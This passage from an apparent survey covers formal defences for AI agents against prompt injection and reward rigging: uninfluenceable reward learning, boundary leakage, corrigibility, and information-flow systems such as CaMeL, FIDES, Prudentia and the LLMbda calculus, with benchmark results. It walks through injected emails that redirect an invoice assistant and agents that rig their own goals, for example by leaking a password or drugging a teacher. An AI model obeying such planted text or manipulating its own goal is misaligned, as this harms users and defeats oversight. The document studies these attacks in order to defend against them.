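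Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but a child who maximises the final score still asks the mother, because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does it when it acts optimally. They also proved that every riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice under some relabelling, which replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages. So a riggable agent may behave sensibly with its current goals, but the same learning process with some other goals would make it act against all of them.

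The remedy they propose is counterfactual. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody *will* write in an envelope in an hour's time can write the note itself. If the instruction refers to what somebody *would have* written if nobody had turned the agent on, forging a note achieves nothing. More generally, the designers choose a default policy $\pi$ and let the reward function be whatever the original process would have learned under that policy:

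$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

Goguen and Meseguer deleted one group's commands to check a system. Armstrong and colleagues similarly delete, in effect, the agent's own choices, but they use the result to define the goal.

Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent on a grid of twelve squares. Money to the north was worth 10 points to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south was worth 1 point to a doctor. Each move subtracted 0.1 points. The father stood one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The counterfactual agent's default was to walk to the mother, so its goal was whatever she would have said. They treated her answer as correct when scoring both agents.

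| What the agents believe | What the standard agent does | Score by its own reckoning | Score under the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

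In the first row, the standard agent wastes moves asking a question whose answer it already knows, because it doesn't count as a banker until it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids asking. Until it asks, its reward function remains an even mixture of the two reward functions, and the money is worth half of 10 points.

### Two different intruders

| | Noninterference for the invoice assistant | Uninfluenceable reward learning |
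|---|---|---|
| Forbidden influence | Text from strangers | The agent's own actions |
| Permitted influence | Instructions from the user and developer | Facts about the environment |
| Protected result | The plan | The reward function |
| What the comparison holds fixed | Trusted input | The environment |

Uninfluenceability and noninterference can each hold without the other. Suppose an assistant takes its goal each morning from the first email in the inbox and can't affect which email that is. The process is uninfluenceable because the goal depends only on a fact about the environment, but any stranger who writes early enough can set the goal, which violates noninterference. Suppose instead that the user and a colleague are both entitled to set the task, and the assistant asks whichever of them it expects to give easier work. Noninterference holds because strangers have no influence, but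 the assistant is rigging its goal as the child did.

One could combine the conditions by dividing the environment into a part $t$, which strangers can't affect, and a part $u$, which they can. The rule $\eta$ would then have to satisfy

$$P(R \mid \eta, t, u) = P(R \mid \eta, t, u')$$

for every $t$, $u$ and $u'$. The agent's actions would have no effect on the right goal because $\eta$ doesn't depend on them, and strangers would have none because changing $u$ makes no difference.

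An agent may also rig a check meant to keep strangers out. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns rewards for admitting people to a private forum if they know the password. If the bot can send only a standard request for the password, it can't affect who knows the password. If it can send any message, its best strategy is to tell everyone the password and then let them in. The invoice assistant made a similar mistake with email D by filling in the amount the sender was supposed to supply.

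Like noninterference, uninfluenceability does not make a goal correct. *Learning and manipulating learning* adapts the puzzle of two guards, one of whom always lies, to an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. If the AI immediately asks a guard at random and believes the answer, its process is a proper learning process, even though it will believe the liar half the time. Working out which guard is truthful before asking seems wiser, but it makes the process riggable, because an AI that expects an inconvenient answer can delay becoming certain or force the guard to give a different one. A comment on the same post describes an agent whose reward is always the amount that its human teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change this goal, so the process is unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher.

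There may not be a fixed fact about what people want. In the discussion of *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, a commenter imagines an agent deciding whether to offer someone heroin or administer it without asking. If the agent administers the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns a reward function that gives 5 for administering and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and it learns a function that gives −1 for administering and 1 for asking. Asking scores higher under both functions, but the agent administers the drug because that earns 5 under the function it would then learn, while asking would earn only 1. A defender of uninfluenceability could reply that the person's refusal beforehand was the real preference, which is plausible for heroin but less so for ordinary tastes. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran argue that people construct their preferences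 partly through interaction with technology. If so, a process that tracks what people currently want will depend on what the agent has done to them.

### Boundaries and infiltration

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a system from the rest, in the sense that once we know the blanket's state, knowing the variables outside it doesn't help us predict those inside. Critch uses this idea to define the boundaries of living systems, with examples ranging from cell membranes to national borders. The definition divides the state of the world at each time into four parts. One could apply this division to an AI agent as follows.

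| Part | Critch's name for it | For the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ | Viscera | Its notes, plan and other internal state |
| $A$ | Active boundary | The tool calls it makes |
| $P$ | Passive boundary | The text it receives |
| $E$ | Environment | Everything else, including people who send emails |

The blanket consists of $A$ and $P$. Critch calls it directed because influence is supposed to go out through $A$ and come in through $P$. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leakage with mutual information, as Clarkson and Schneider did for contamination. Inward leakage, or **infiltration**, at time $t$ is

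$$I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1};\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t).$$

Inward leakage is how much information the environment provides about the system's next internal state and actions, beyond what the system's current state, actions and perceptions provide. The average or maximum over time is the overall measure. A similar formula gives outward leakage, called exfiltration.

Suppose an intruder tosses a coin and, depending on the result, breaks into the assistant's notes and writes "pay" or "hold". This step has 1 bit of infiltration, because the new entry depends on something outside that the assistant never perceived. If the intruder instead emails "pay" or "hold" and the assistant obeys, the infiltration is zero, because the email is part of $P$ and the formula takes $P$ as given. In Biba's comparison, infiltration counts the knife but not the poisoned food. A perfect boundary in Critch's sense therefore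 does not protect against prompt injection.

Extending the idea to prompt injection would take a smaller boundary inside the assistant. Let $G$ be the goal, $T$ the trusted messages that arrive, and $X$ everything else, including emails and the rest of the assistant's memory. One could require that

$$I(G_{t+1};\, X_t \mid G_t, T_t) = 0.$$

The next goal could then depend on the current goal and the user's instructions, but knowing the contents of an email would not help us predict it any better. Memory has to be part of $X$, because otherwise an email could enter the notes at one step and change the goal at the next. Like contamination, this measure depends on a probability distribution, so it would miss a special code that appears in none of the distribution's histories.

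### Agents without a goal variable

Armstrong and colleagues could prove theorems about goals because they represented the reward function as a separate variable in a causal diagram. This let them define precisely whether an agent can rig its goal, in terms of how that variable depends on the agent's policy. Critch's formalism has no separate variable for the goal. The nearest equivalent is a decision rule, which gives the probabilities of the system's next internal state and actions from its current state, actions and perceptions. Such a rule can describe a system perfectly only if there is no infiltration. Critch also requires a living system to make decisions that sustain its boundary and its decision-making, which is closer to invariance than to independence.

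A trained language model has no labelled reward function and no agreed place to look for one. This is a serious problem because, as Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote, any agent that maximises a learned reward also maximises a single fixed reward function, which scores each history by the goals it would lead to. The child who rigs the choice of career behaves exactly like one who has always had the goal of hearing the word "banker". We can call the first child's process riggable only because somebody specified which part of the child was the learning process and which was the goal. Observers of a trained network have to make that division themselves. An assistant that forwards invoices after reading email C may have changed its goal, or it may always have had the goal of doing what the latest message says.

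Treating the decision rule as the goal creates a different problem. Critch suggests that the rule's parameters could be a neural network's weights. But an assistant's weights don't usually change when it reads email, so by this standard its decision rule is the same before and after it starts forwarding invoices. Locating the goal in the network's changing internal state avoids this result, but brings back the problem of isolating the relevant part of that state.

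The counterfactual remedy is also somewhat less reliable for language models. A designer can tell a model to do what the user would have wanted if nobody had turned the model on. Armstrong and colleagues require that the agent properly obey such an instruction, but an agent vulnerable to prompt injection may stop obeying it after reading one email.

### Who may correct the agent

A goal that nothing can influence can't be corrected if it turns out to be wrong. Alignment researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people change its values. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes this as a safety net that would let developers test and improve an AI without worrying that it was looking for ways to subvert them. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* likewise lists willingness to update its utility function among the things an AI needs in order to learn human values.

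Armstrong and colleagues accept that their conditions conflict with letting people modify a process while the agent is running. They expect that such a process "will almost certainly be riggable", so its designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. If people can rewrite the goal, the agent may gain by influencing them.

An AI that accepts every change to its values is no better than one that resists every change. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* responds to the complaint that safety researchers call an AI dangerous if it resists attempts to change its values, but object that anyone could easily turn it evil if it doesn't. The two objections are compatible if they concern changes by different people. An assistant should accept a correction from its user and reject the same words from a stranger. Noninterference allows this because it restricts only untrusted input.

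Critch similarly distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. Two single-celled organisms called Alex and Bailey may open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working, and that rule leads Bailey to open its membrane, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. Such consent isn't enough for an AI agent, because an assistant that obeys email C is also following its own decision rule, even though that rule makes it gullible. Robust endorsement requires the assistant's decision to accept new instructions to depend only on trusted input.

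Even then, someone else may influence the user. Suppose a stranger claims in email B that the price of order 114 has risen to 450 euros. The assistant passes this on as fact, and the user replies, "Then pay 450." The stranger has changed the assistant's goal through the user. This doesn't violate noninterference, because noninterference compares only runs in which the user gives the same instructions.

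The counterfactual method would prevent the assistant from gaining by misleading its user, but it would also weaken honest corrections. If the user saw the assistant paying the wrong supplier, they might tell it to stop. They would never have said this with the assistant turned off, so the assistant could treat the message as evidence of what they had wanted all along, but not as a new instruction. If it was already certain of what they had wanted, it would keep paying that supplier.

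## 2024 to early 2026: agents that label what they read

Engineers who wanted firm guarantees protected an agent's tool calls rather than its goal, because nobody can reliably locate the goal in a language model. From 2024 they adapted Denning's labels and Biba's integrity levels to agents. The program around the model labels each piece of text by its source and checks the labels before it carries out a call that could do harm.

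### Why labels spread

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that initially labels the user's request and the system prompt as trusted and a stranger's email as untrusted. As in Denning's scheme, anything derived from both trusted and untrusted text is untrusted. A second label, for secrecy, lists the people who may read a text, and a text derived from several sources may be read only by people on every source's list. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose inbox holds a sales preview from Priya and a question about sales from Marco. Once an agent has read both emails, its reply carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send the reply to Marco without asking.

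In an ordinary program, the code shows which variables go into an assignment. A language model can draw on its whole input for every token it writes, and no one can say with certainty which parts mattered. Costa and colleagues therefore give each output the combined label of everything in the model's input. After the invoice assistant reads an email, its context (all the text it has received so far) is untrusted. Every request it writes from then on is also untrusted, even a request for a payment that the email did not influence. If payments require a trusted request, the assistant can no longer make them, as would happen under Biba's low-water mark policy.

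One way around this is to estimate which parts of the context influenced an output. Siddiqui and colleagues tried this in 2024 by looking for a smaller set of messages that leads the model to a similar response, then generating the response again from those messages alone. *RTBAS* (2025) describes an agent that estimates influence from the model's attention or by asking another model. The agent carries out calls it judges safe and asks the user to confirm the rest. If an estimate is wrong, a call that a stranger influenced could be treated as trusted.

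Another way is to keep untrusted text out of the context. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao did this in 2024 with f-secure, a system in which an isolated planner writes structured steps and a separate component carries them out. They proved that untrusted results could not compromise the steps. Costa and colleagues object that the implementation still let implicit flows reach the plan. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, add that f-secure did not check the arguments of every tool call, so an uncompromised step could still run on untrusted data.

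### One model plans and another reads

The programmer Simon Willison had proposed a similar separation in 2023, the dual LLM pattern. A planner decides what to do without seeing untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this pattern into a complete agent. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how it works:

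1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an email or web page, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
4. Each value carries tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, recording its sources and who may read it.
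5. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

For the invoice assistant, the plan might be:

```
email  := find_email("invoice for order 114")
amount := ask_quarantined("total due, in euros", email)
if amount = 400 then pay(account_on_file, 400)
else tell_user("The invoice does not match the order.")
```

The instruction in email C reaches the quarantined model, which can't forward anything. At worst, the model returns a wrong value for `amount`. The plan has no line for forwarding invoices, so no value of `amount` will cause the assistant to forward them.

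The tags guard against attacks that don't change the plan, such as an invoice for the right amount that lists a thief's account number. If the plan took the account number from the invoice, a policy that requires the payee to come from a trusted source would block the payment.

In the plan above, both arguments of `pay` come from trusted sources, yet the email determines whether the payment happens. This is an implicit flow, and a policy that checks only the arguments' sources will miss it unless the interpreter also tracks the condition. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's exceptions and dynamic types make strong guarantees about information flow difficult, and that a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions would be better. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small formal language for agents that comes with a noninterference guarantee. Girrens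 and Wang point out that CaMeL's protection also depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. "Comparable" may be too generous, since Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite the original evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES and put the loss in completed tasks at up to 30% for defences of this type.

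### FIDES

CaMeL's planner can include conditions in its plan but can't revise the plan after seeing a result. FIDES, an agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses the ordinary loop, where the model chooses one call at a time. It hides untrusted results from the planner by default. The planner can choose to read them, but doing so can restrict which tool calls it may make afterward.

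When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the label of each part with the label of the context. If adding a part would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For example, the planner may see an email's trusted date but only a name such as `#read_emails_0.body` in place of its untrusted body. The planner can pass this name to another tool, for instance to forward the email without reading the body, and FIDES fills in the contents, with their label, when it makes the call.

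If the planner needs information from a variable, it can inspect the variable, which puts the contents into its context and makes the context untrusted. It can instead query a quarantined model about the contents and store the answer in a new variable. The planner can restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no or to a choice from a short list, and the decoding software then prevents the quarantined model from writing anything else.

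The label also records the data's form. A yes-or-no answer from an email is still untrusted, but its label shows that it carries at most one bit, so a policy can accept it where it would reject free text. This is a kind of endorsement that uses channel capacity to limit a stranger's influence.

FIDES checks two main policies before tool calls.

**Trusted action.** A consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the model chose it in a trusted context. In the strictest form, all the arguments must be trusted too. If $\ell_f$ is the label of the choice, $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$ are the labels of the arguments, and $\sqcup$ combines labels, the requirement is

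$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = \text{trusted}.$$

A looser form protects only some arguments. For example, when the agent sends a message, the decision to send it and the recipient may have to come from trusted sources, while the text can come from a web search.

**Permitted flow.** A call may send data $d$ to a group of recipients $R$ only if all of them are allowed to read it:

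$$R \subseteq \text{readers}(d).$$

The second policy doesn't stop prompt injection by itself, but it limits what an attacker can gain. For example, the server that connects agents to GitHub can label text from public code repositories as untrusted and public, and text from private ones as trusted and private. An experimental feature in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool combines the labels of everything the agent has read and checks them before certain tool calls. An agent that has read both kinds of text isn't allowed to post to a public page, because a stranger's text might be making it publish private code. An agent that has read only public text is allowed to post, so a stranger's text could still make it post a silly comment.

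Kolluri and colleagues allow a tool to send data out if either policy is satisfied. This amounts to robust declassification, since the agent can reveal something to a new person only when untrusted text has not influenced the choice. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES is also available to other developers in the company's Agent Framework.

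### The invoices in FIDES

Suppose the invoice assistant runs on FIDES, and the supplier's account number is in a trusted address book.

| Step | What the planner does | What it learns | Its context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the supplier's account | The account number | Trusted |
| 2 | Searches the inbox for the invoice | The name of a variable holding the email | Trusted |
| 3 | Asks the quarantined model whether the total is 400 euros, yes or no | The name of a variable holding the answer | Trusted |
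| 4 | Inspects the answer | "Yes" for A and C, "no" for B | Untrusted, at most one bit |
| 5 | Requests the payment for A and C, or tells the user about B | Whether the policy allows it | Untrusted, at most one bit |

At step 5, the strict policy blocks the payment for A and C because one bit from a stranger has entered the context. The assistant can do its job without asking anyone only if the designers choose a policy that accepts a yes-or-no answer. The sender can then influence whether 400 euros goes to the supplier's usual account, but nothing else about the payment.

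That bit can still be wrong. The sender of an invoice for 450 euros could include text that makes the quarantined model answer "yes". Email D, which gives the amount due as "as stated in your order", might get a "yes" even without such text, because the question contains the number that the sender didn't know. CaMeL's plan avoids the second mistake by having the model return the amount and comparing it with 400 in code.

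### What the policies guarantee

With the strict policy, FIDES's integrity guarantee is that it carries out a consequential call only if the model that chose the call had received only trusted text. This holds because the combined label is trusted only if every part of it is.

Under this policy, two runs with the same request and trusted data but different emails make the same consequential calls, which is noninterference with those calls as the protected output. Until the planner inspects an email, it receives the same text in both runs, including variable names, so it makes the same choices. If it inspects an email in one run, it does so at the same point in the other. From then on, its context is untrusted in both runs, and the policy blocks every consequential call.

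Costa and colleagues assume for their formal analysis that the model is deterministic. If it chooses at random, the same reasoning shows that each choice has the same probability in both runs. The other assumptions are harder to meet:

- The user, the system prompt, the model, and the tools and their descriptions are all trustworthy.
- Every label is correct, and the list of consequential tools is complete.
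- The visible parts of a tool's result do not depend on strangers. In Microsoft's tests, the planner received a separate variable for each field of each email, so it could count the emails, and anyone can add one to that count.

The last of these is the problem Olga had when her screen showed the number of messages. The claim also weakens when a policy accepts yes-or-no answers, because the two runs may then differ by one bit for each answer the planner inspects.

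For secrets, FIDES guarantees only **explicit secrecy**. Let $g$ be the combined effect of one particular sequence of tool calls on stored data, and write $d_1 =_L d_2$ if two sets of data differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \implies g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

The definition keeps the sequence of calls fixed and changes the secrets, so it ignores what someone could learn from the agent's choice of sequence. Suppose the user asks for a public brochure to go to a customer only if the company has more than 10,000 euros in the bank. The brochure contains no secrets, but a customer who receives it can infer something about the balance.

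Full noninterference would close this gap, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive. Once an agent had used a tool that might read a secret, it essentially could not use any tool with publicly visible effects. The trusted-action policy imposes the same kind of ban for integrity because it checks the context in which the model made its choice, whereas the permitted-flow policy checks only the data the agent sends.

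None of this protects the model's goal. After the planner inspects a malicious email, nothing in FIDES prevents it from adopting the attacker's aim and repeatedly requesting forbidden calls, all of which the policy blocks. AgentDojo's scoring shows that something like this happens. It counted some attacks as successful in which the agent had done what the attacker asked as far as it could, but a policy had blocked the call the attacker wanted.

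Untrusted text can influence an agent without a consequential call. Costa and colleagues mention an email that instructs the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The planner then sends the empty summary to the right person at the right time, and no policy blocks it unless the text of the message must also be trusted. FIDES also treats its final reply to the user as inconsequential, so a stranger's false claim about a price can reach the user. Labels record that the claim came from a stranger, but not whether it misled anyone. That is a question about the integrity of judgement, which other researchers took up in 2025 and 2026.

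### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a final response would solve it whatever the data turned out to be. Let $S(d)$ be the set of sequences that solve the task when the stored data is $d$. The task is data independent if

$$\bigcap_{d} S(d) \neq \varnothing.$$

The task "send my three latest emails to a colleague" is data independent because the agent can pass the emails on without reading them. The task "summarise my three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague" is also data independent if a quarantined model writes the summary. In both cases, the agent can refer to the unread text by a variable name.

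The task "Check my emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, put it in my calendar" is data dependent. The agent should add a calendar entry only if the inbox contains a request, so no single sequence of actions works in both cases. The invoice task is also data dependent, because email A requires a payment and email B forbids it.

For these tasks, one yes-or-no answer is enough to choose between the alternatives. A short list can cover more alternatives, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding an email or sending an out-of-office reply, but the designer or the planner has to write it before reading the text. There is no such list for "Do the tasks in today's to-do list" or for the GitLab agent's decision to summarise a second issue. To do such tasks, the planner has to read the text itself, and it can then no longer act on it without permission.

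AgentDojo contains all three kinds of task, in very different proportions:

| Kind of task | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same calls whatever the data, no reading needed | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Same calls, but a quarantined model must read something | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Calls depend on the data | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES fails many of these by design, because reading the file makes the context untrusted and the policy then blocks the transaction.

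### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues paired each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with the attacks planted in the same environment, using 36 attacks in total. The attacker knew which tools the agent had. With GPT-4o as the model, attacks on an agent without defences succeeded in 152 pairings, after corrections for cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. They succeeded in 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and in 20 against the best probabilistic defence tested, in which the model first discards the tools it doesn't expect to need. With FIDES's policies on, no attack succeeded against any of the agents.

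The zero is partly due to how the researchers assigned the labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. They did this to get a clear baseline, but a company deploying an agent doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

The policies kept the agents from completing many tasks even when nobody attacked. The figures below are the shares of tasks completed with GPT-4o, averaged over five runs.

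| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policies, but nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In the second row, labels spread unchecked, so one untrusted message early in a banking task is enough to prevent a transfer later. Hiding untrusted text recovers part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where most tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway and the variables only confused GPT-4o. On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the agent that had policies but hid nothing. With o1, a reasoning model, the advantage grew to 16 points, and FIDES's share of completed travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

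In one banking task, the agent succeeded for a dubious reason. The user asked it to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, which were labeled trusted, but not the transaction's description, which was hidden. It decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password, which broke no policy. But if a stranger can choose the amount of a transaction, the trusted label is wrong, and the stranger can influence a consequential action.

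Girrens and Wang later tested a stricter rule with SPA, an agent that writes its whole plan before any tool runs. A checker rejects the plan if untrusted data would reach an action that requires trusted data. On AgentDojo, the check reduced the attack success rate to zero, but it also cut the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from rejecting legitimate plans in which an action had to use something the agent had looked up.

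SPA also keeps labels from one request to the next. Girrens and Wang imagine a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the invoice contains a thief's account number, the attack does no harm until Tuesday. SPA stores the details with their original label and gives Tuesday's planner only a description of the kind of data stored, not their contents. In tests with several requests in a row, 0.2% of attacks succeeded.

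### How often an agent has to ask

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these are unfair to agents that use labels. The agent with labels may never break a policy, while its competitor may do anything, as though a person had approved its every action. Real products often ask the user for approval. GitHub Copilot Chat, for instance, lets its model read files freely but requires the user to approve other tool calls. People who get many such requests start approving them without looking, so the researchers measured how much approval each agent needs.

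For a run $\tau$, let $v(\tau)$ be the number of tool calls that fail the policy check and so need a person's approval. The **human-in-the-loop load** is the sum of $v(\tau)$ over all the tasks an agent completes successfully. **TCR@k** is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ approvals each:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{number of tasks completed with } v(\tau) \le k}{\text{number of tasks}}.$$

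TCR@0 measures what the agent can do alone. An agent that fails a difficult task adds nothing to its load, so readers need TCR@0 to interpret the load.

They also built an agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. Unlike FIDES's planner, Prudentia's has access to the label of its context and the policy on each tool. Before it inspects a variable, it must write down why it needs to and which calls it intends to make afterwards. The results below are for o3-mini on AgentDojo. The agent in the first row has no labels and asks before every consequential call.

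| Agent | Approvals needed over all completed tasks | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels, but nothing hidden | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals to FIDES's 36.8, and completed 73.2% of the tasks to FIDES's 75.7% when approvals were unlimited.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The same models without labels were diverted from the user's task in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. Prudentia also completed more tasks in almost every setting, probably because the planted text never reached its planner and so couldn't distract it. But WASP has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and both are data independent,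 so the result is little evidence of how Prudentia would perform on data-dependent tasks such as paying an invoice.

These measurements rest on the assumption that an agent without labels must ask for approval before every consequential call. A user who trusts a newer model to ignore nearly all injections may let it act without asking. Labels would give that user a stronger guarantee but would not make the agent more autonomous. Kolluri and colleagues also accept that labels can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks. A model that misreads a trusted request may still pay the wrong bill, even if every label is correct.

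Prudentia interrupts the user less often partly because it can ask them to endorse a text rather than approve each call. Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list of ten items, each needing a consequential call. An agent that reads the email and then asks for approval of each call will interrupt the user ten times. Prudentia can ask the user once to endorse the email. It then treats the text as trusted, keeps its context trusted, and carries out all ten items without asking again.

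The count assumes that nobody is attacking and that the user would have approved everything. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the list, a user who approves calls one by one can notice it when the agent asks to carry it out. A user who endorses the email has to notice the item beforehand, in the middle of a long text, because endorsement gives it the same standing as the user's own instructions.

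## February to July 2026: a noninterference proof for arbitrary agent programs

The guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES apply to particular designs. An engineer who changes the design, perhaps by letting the agent retry after an error, must recheck whether untrusted text can affect a payment. Between February and July 2026, Garby, Gordon and Sands developed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, and proved a noninterference theorem about programs written in it. The theorem also covers models that choose at random, which Costa and colleagues left out of their analysis of FIDES.

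### Conversations, generated code and labels

A lambda calculus is a minimal programming language made almost entirely of functions. LLMbda adds a conversation with a language model and four operations on it. A program can `send` a message, `recv` the model's response, `clear` the conversation, or `fork` it, which means running some code on a copy and then going back to the original. These are enough to build a quarantined model in one line, where `ask` sends a message and receives the response:

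```
amount := fork(clear; ask("Total due, in euros? " + email))
```

The program adds the email only to an emptied copy of the conversation, then discards that copy. The same language can express an ordinary agent that reads everything into one conversation, and the theorem covers both programs.

LLMbda treats each response as code. A response might be a number or a function that looks up an invoice and pays it. The program can then run that function, which is how an agent carries out a plan that a model has written.

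Every value carries a label, and labels spread as in Denning's scheme. Each conversation has one label that covers everything in it, so after an email goes in, all later responses are untrusted. The interpreter also keeps a label for the current point in the program, which becomes untrusted when untrusted data determines which branch runs. Anything the program computes there inherits that label. The code in a response runs with its conversation's label, so no code that a model writes after reading an email can produce a trusted value. The proof therefore needs no assumption about what the model writes.

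Tools use `assert` to stop the program if a value's label is unacceptable. Garby, Gordon and Sands illustrate this with an agent whose user wants to send Bob a reminder about a meeting. Bob's email ends with a planted postscript that asks for a cancellation notice instead. An ordinary agent sends the cancellation, which is labelled untrusted because the email was in the conversation. Without the postscript, the agent sends the correct reminder, but this is also labelled untrusted for the same reason.

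A second agent writes its plan before it reads the email. The plan contains the subject and body of the reminder and uses a quarantined model only to get Bob's address. The sending tool checks that the subject and body are trusted, and the reminder goes out as intended. By the theorem, nothing in the email could have changed those two fields. The theorem does not protect the recipient's address, which is labeled untrusted.

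Conversations also create a new kind of implicit flow. Suppose a program does this:

```
ask("Remember: forward = no")
if email_asks_for_copies then ask("Now forward = yes")
forward := ask("What is forward?")
```

If the email doesn't ask for copies, the second message is never sent, and the conversation and the answer "no" both stay trusted. But that "no" depends on the email, as the variable `b` did in Fenton's program. LLMbda therefore stops any program that tries to add to a trusted conversation from a branch that untrusted data selected. Stopping reveals one bit, after which the program can't reveal any more. Garby, Gordon and Sands found that CaMeL's interpreter lacked such a check, so information could get past its tags repeatedly.

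### Comparing runs that may not finish

The definition of noninterference for such programs uses a hypothetical observer who sees only trusted values. Two starting states are indistinguishable if they look the same to this observer. For example, the invoice assistant with email A in its inbox is indistinguishable from the same assistant with email C if both emails are labelled untrusted.

Because the model's output is random, the same starting state can lead to different results. Let $\mu(q)$ be the probability that a run from the first state finishes with a result that looks like $q$ to the observer, and let $\nu(q)$ be the same for the second state. Summed over all $q$, each of $\mu$ and $\nu$ may total less than 1, because some runs loop forever or stop at a failed `assert`.

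If the condition required $\mu = \nu$, an email would violate it merely by causing a failed `assert`. Garby, Gordon and Sands tried comparing only the runs that finish and found this incorrect. For example, suppose a planner chooses with equal probability between "pay if the amount matches" and "ask the user first", and email C makes every run with the second plan loop forever. Among the runs that finish, the share that pay without asking rises from 50% to 100%, even though the email only stopped some runs.

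They took their solution from Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2023), in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information*, which gave the first general definition of termination-insensitive properties. It replaces the demand for equal observations with a demand for compatible ones. Roughly, two observations are compatible if they could become equal by finishing more often. For probabilities, this means that some third distribution $\omega$ is at least as large as both:

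$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q) \ \text{ and } \ \nu(q) \le \omega(q) \ \text{ for every } q, \qquad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1.$$

The smallest candidate for $\omega$ assigns each result the larger of its two probabilities, so it is enough to check whether these larger values add up to at most 1.

| What the observer sees | With email A | With email C | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan: pay if the amount matches | 50% | 30% | 50% |
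| Plan: ask the user first | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Nothing, because the run never finishes | 10% | 20% | |

The last column adds up to exactly 100%, so the two distributions are compatible. If email C raised the second plan to 51%, they would be incompatible.

A program has **termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference** if indistinguishable starting states always give compatible distributions. For a deterministic model, this is the same as the older termination-insensitive condition. If every run finishes, the new definition requires equal probabilities.

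The definition also limits how far two runs can differ. Let $\mathrm{div}(\mu)$ be the probability that a run never finishes. Then

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q)-\nu(q)| \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{div}(\mu)+\mathrm{div}(\nu)}{2}.$$

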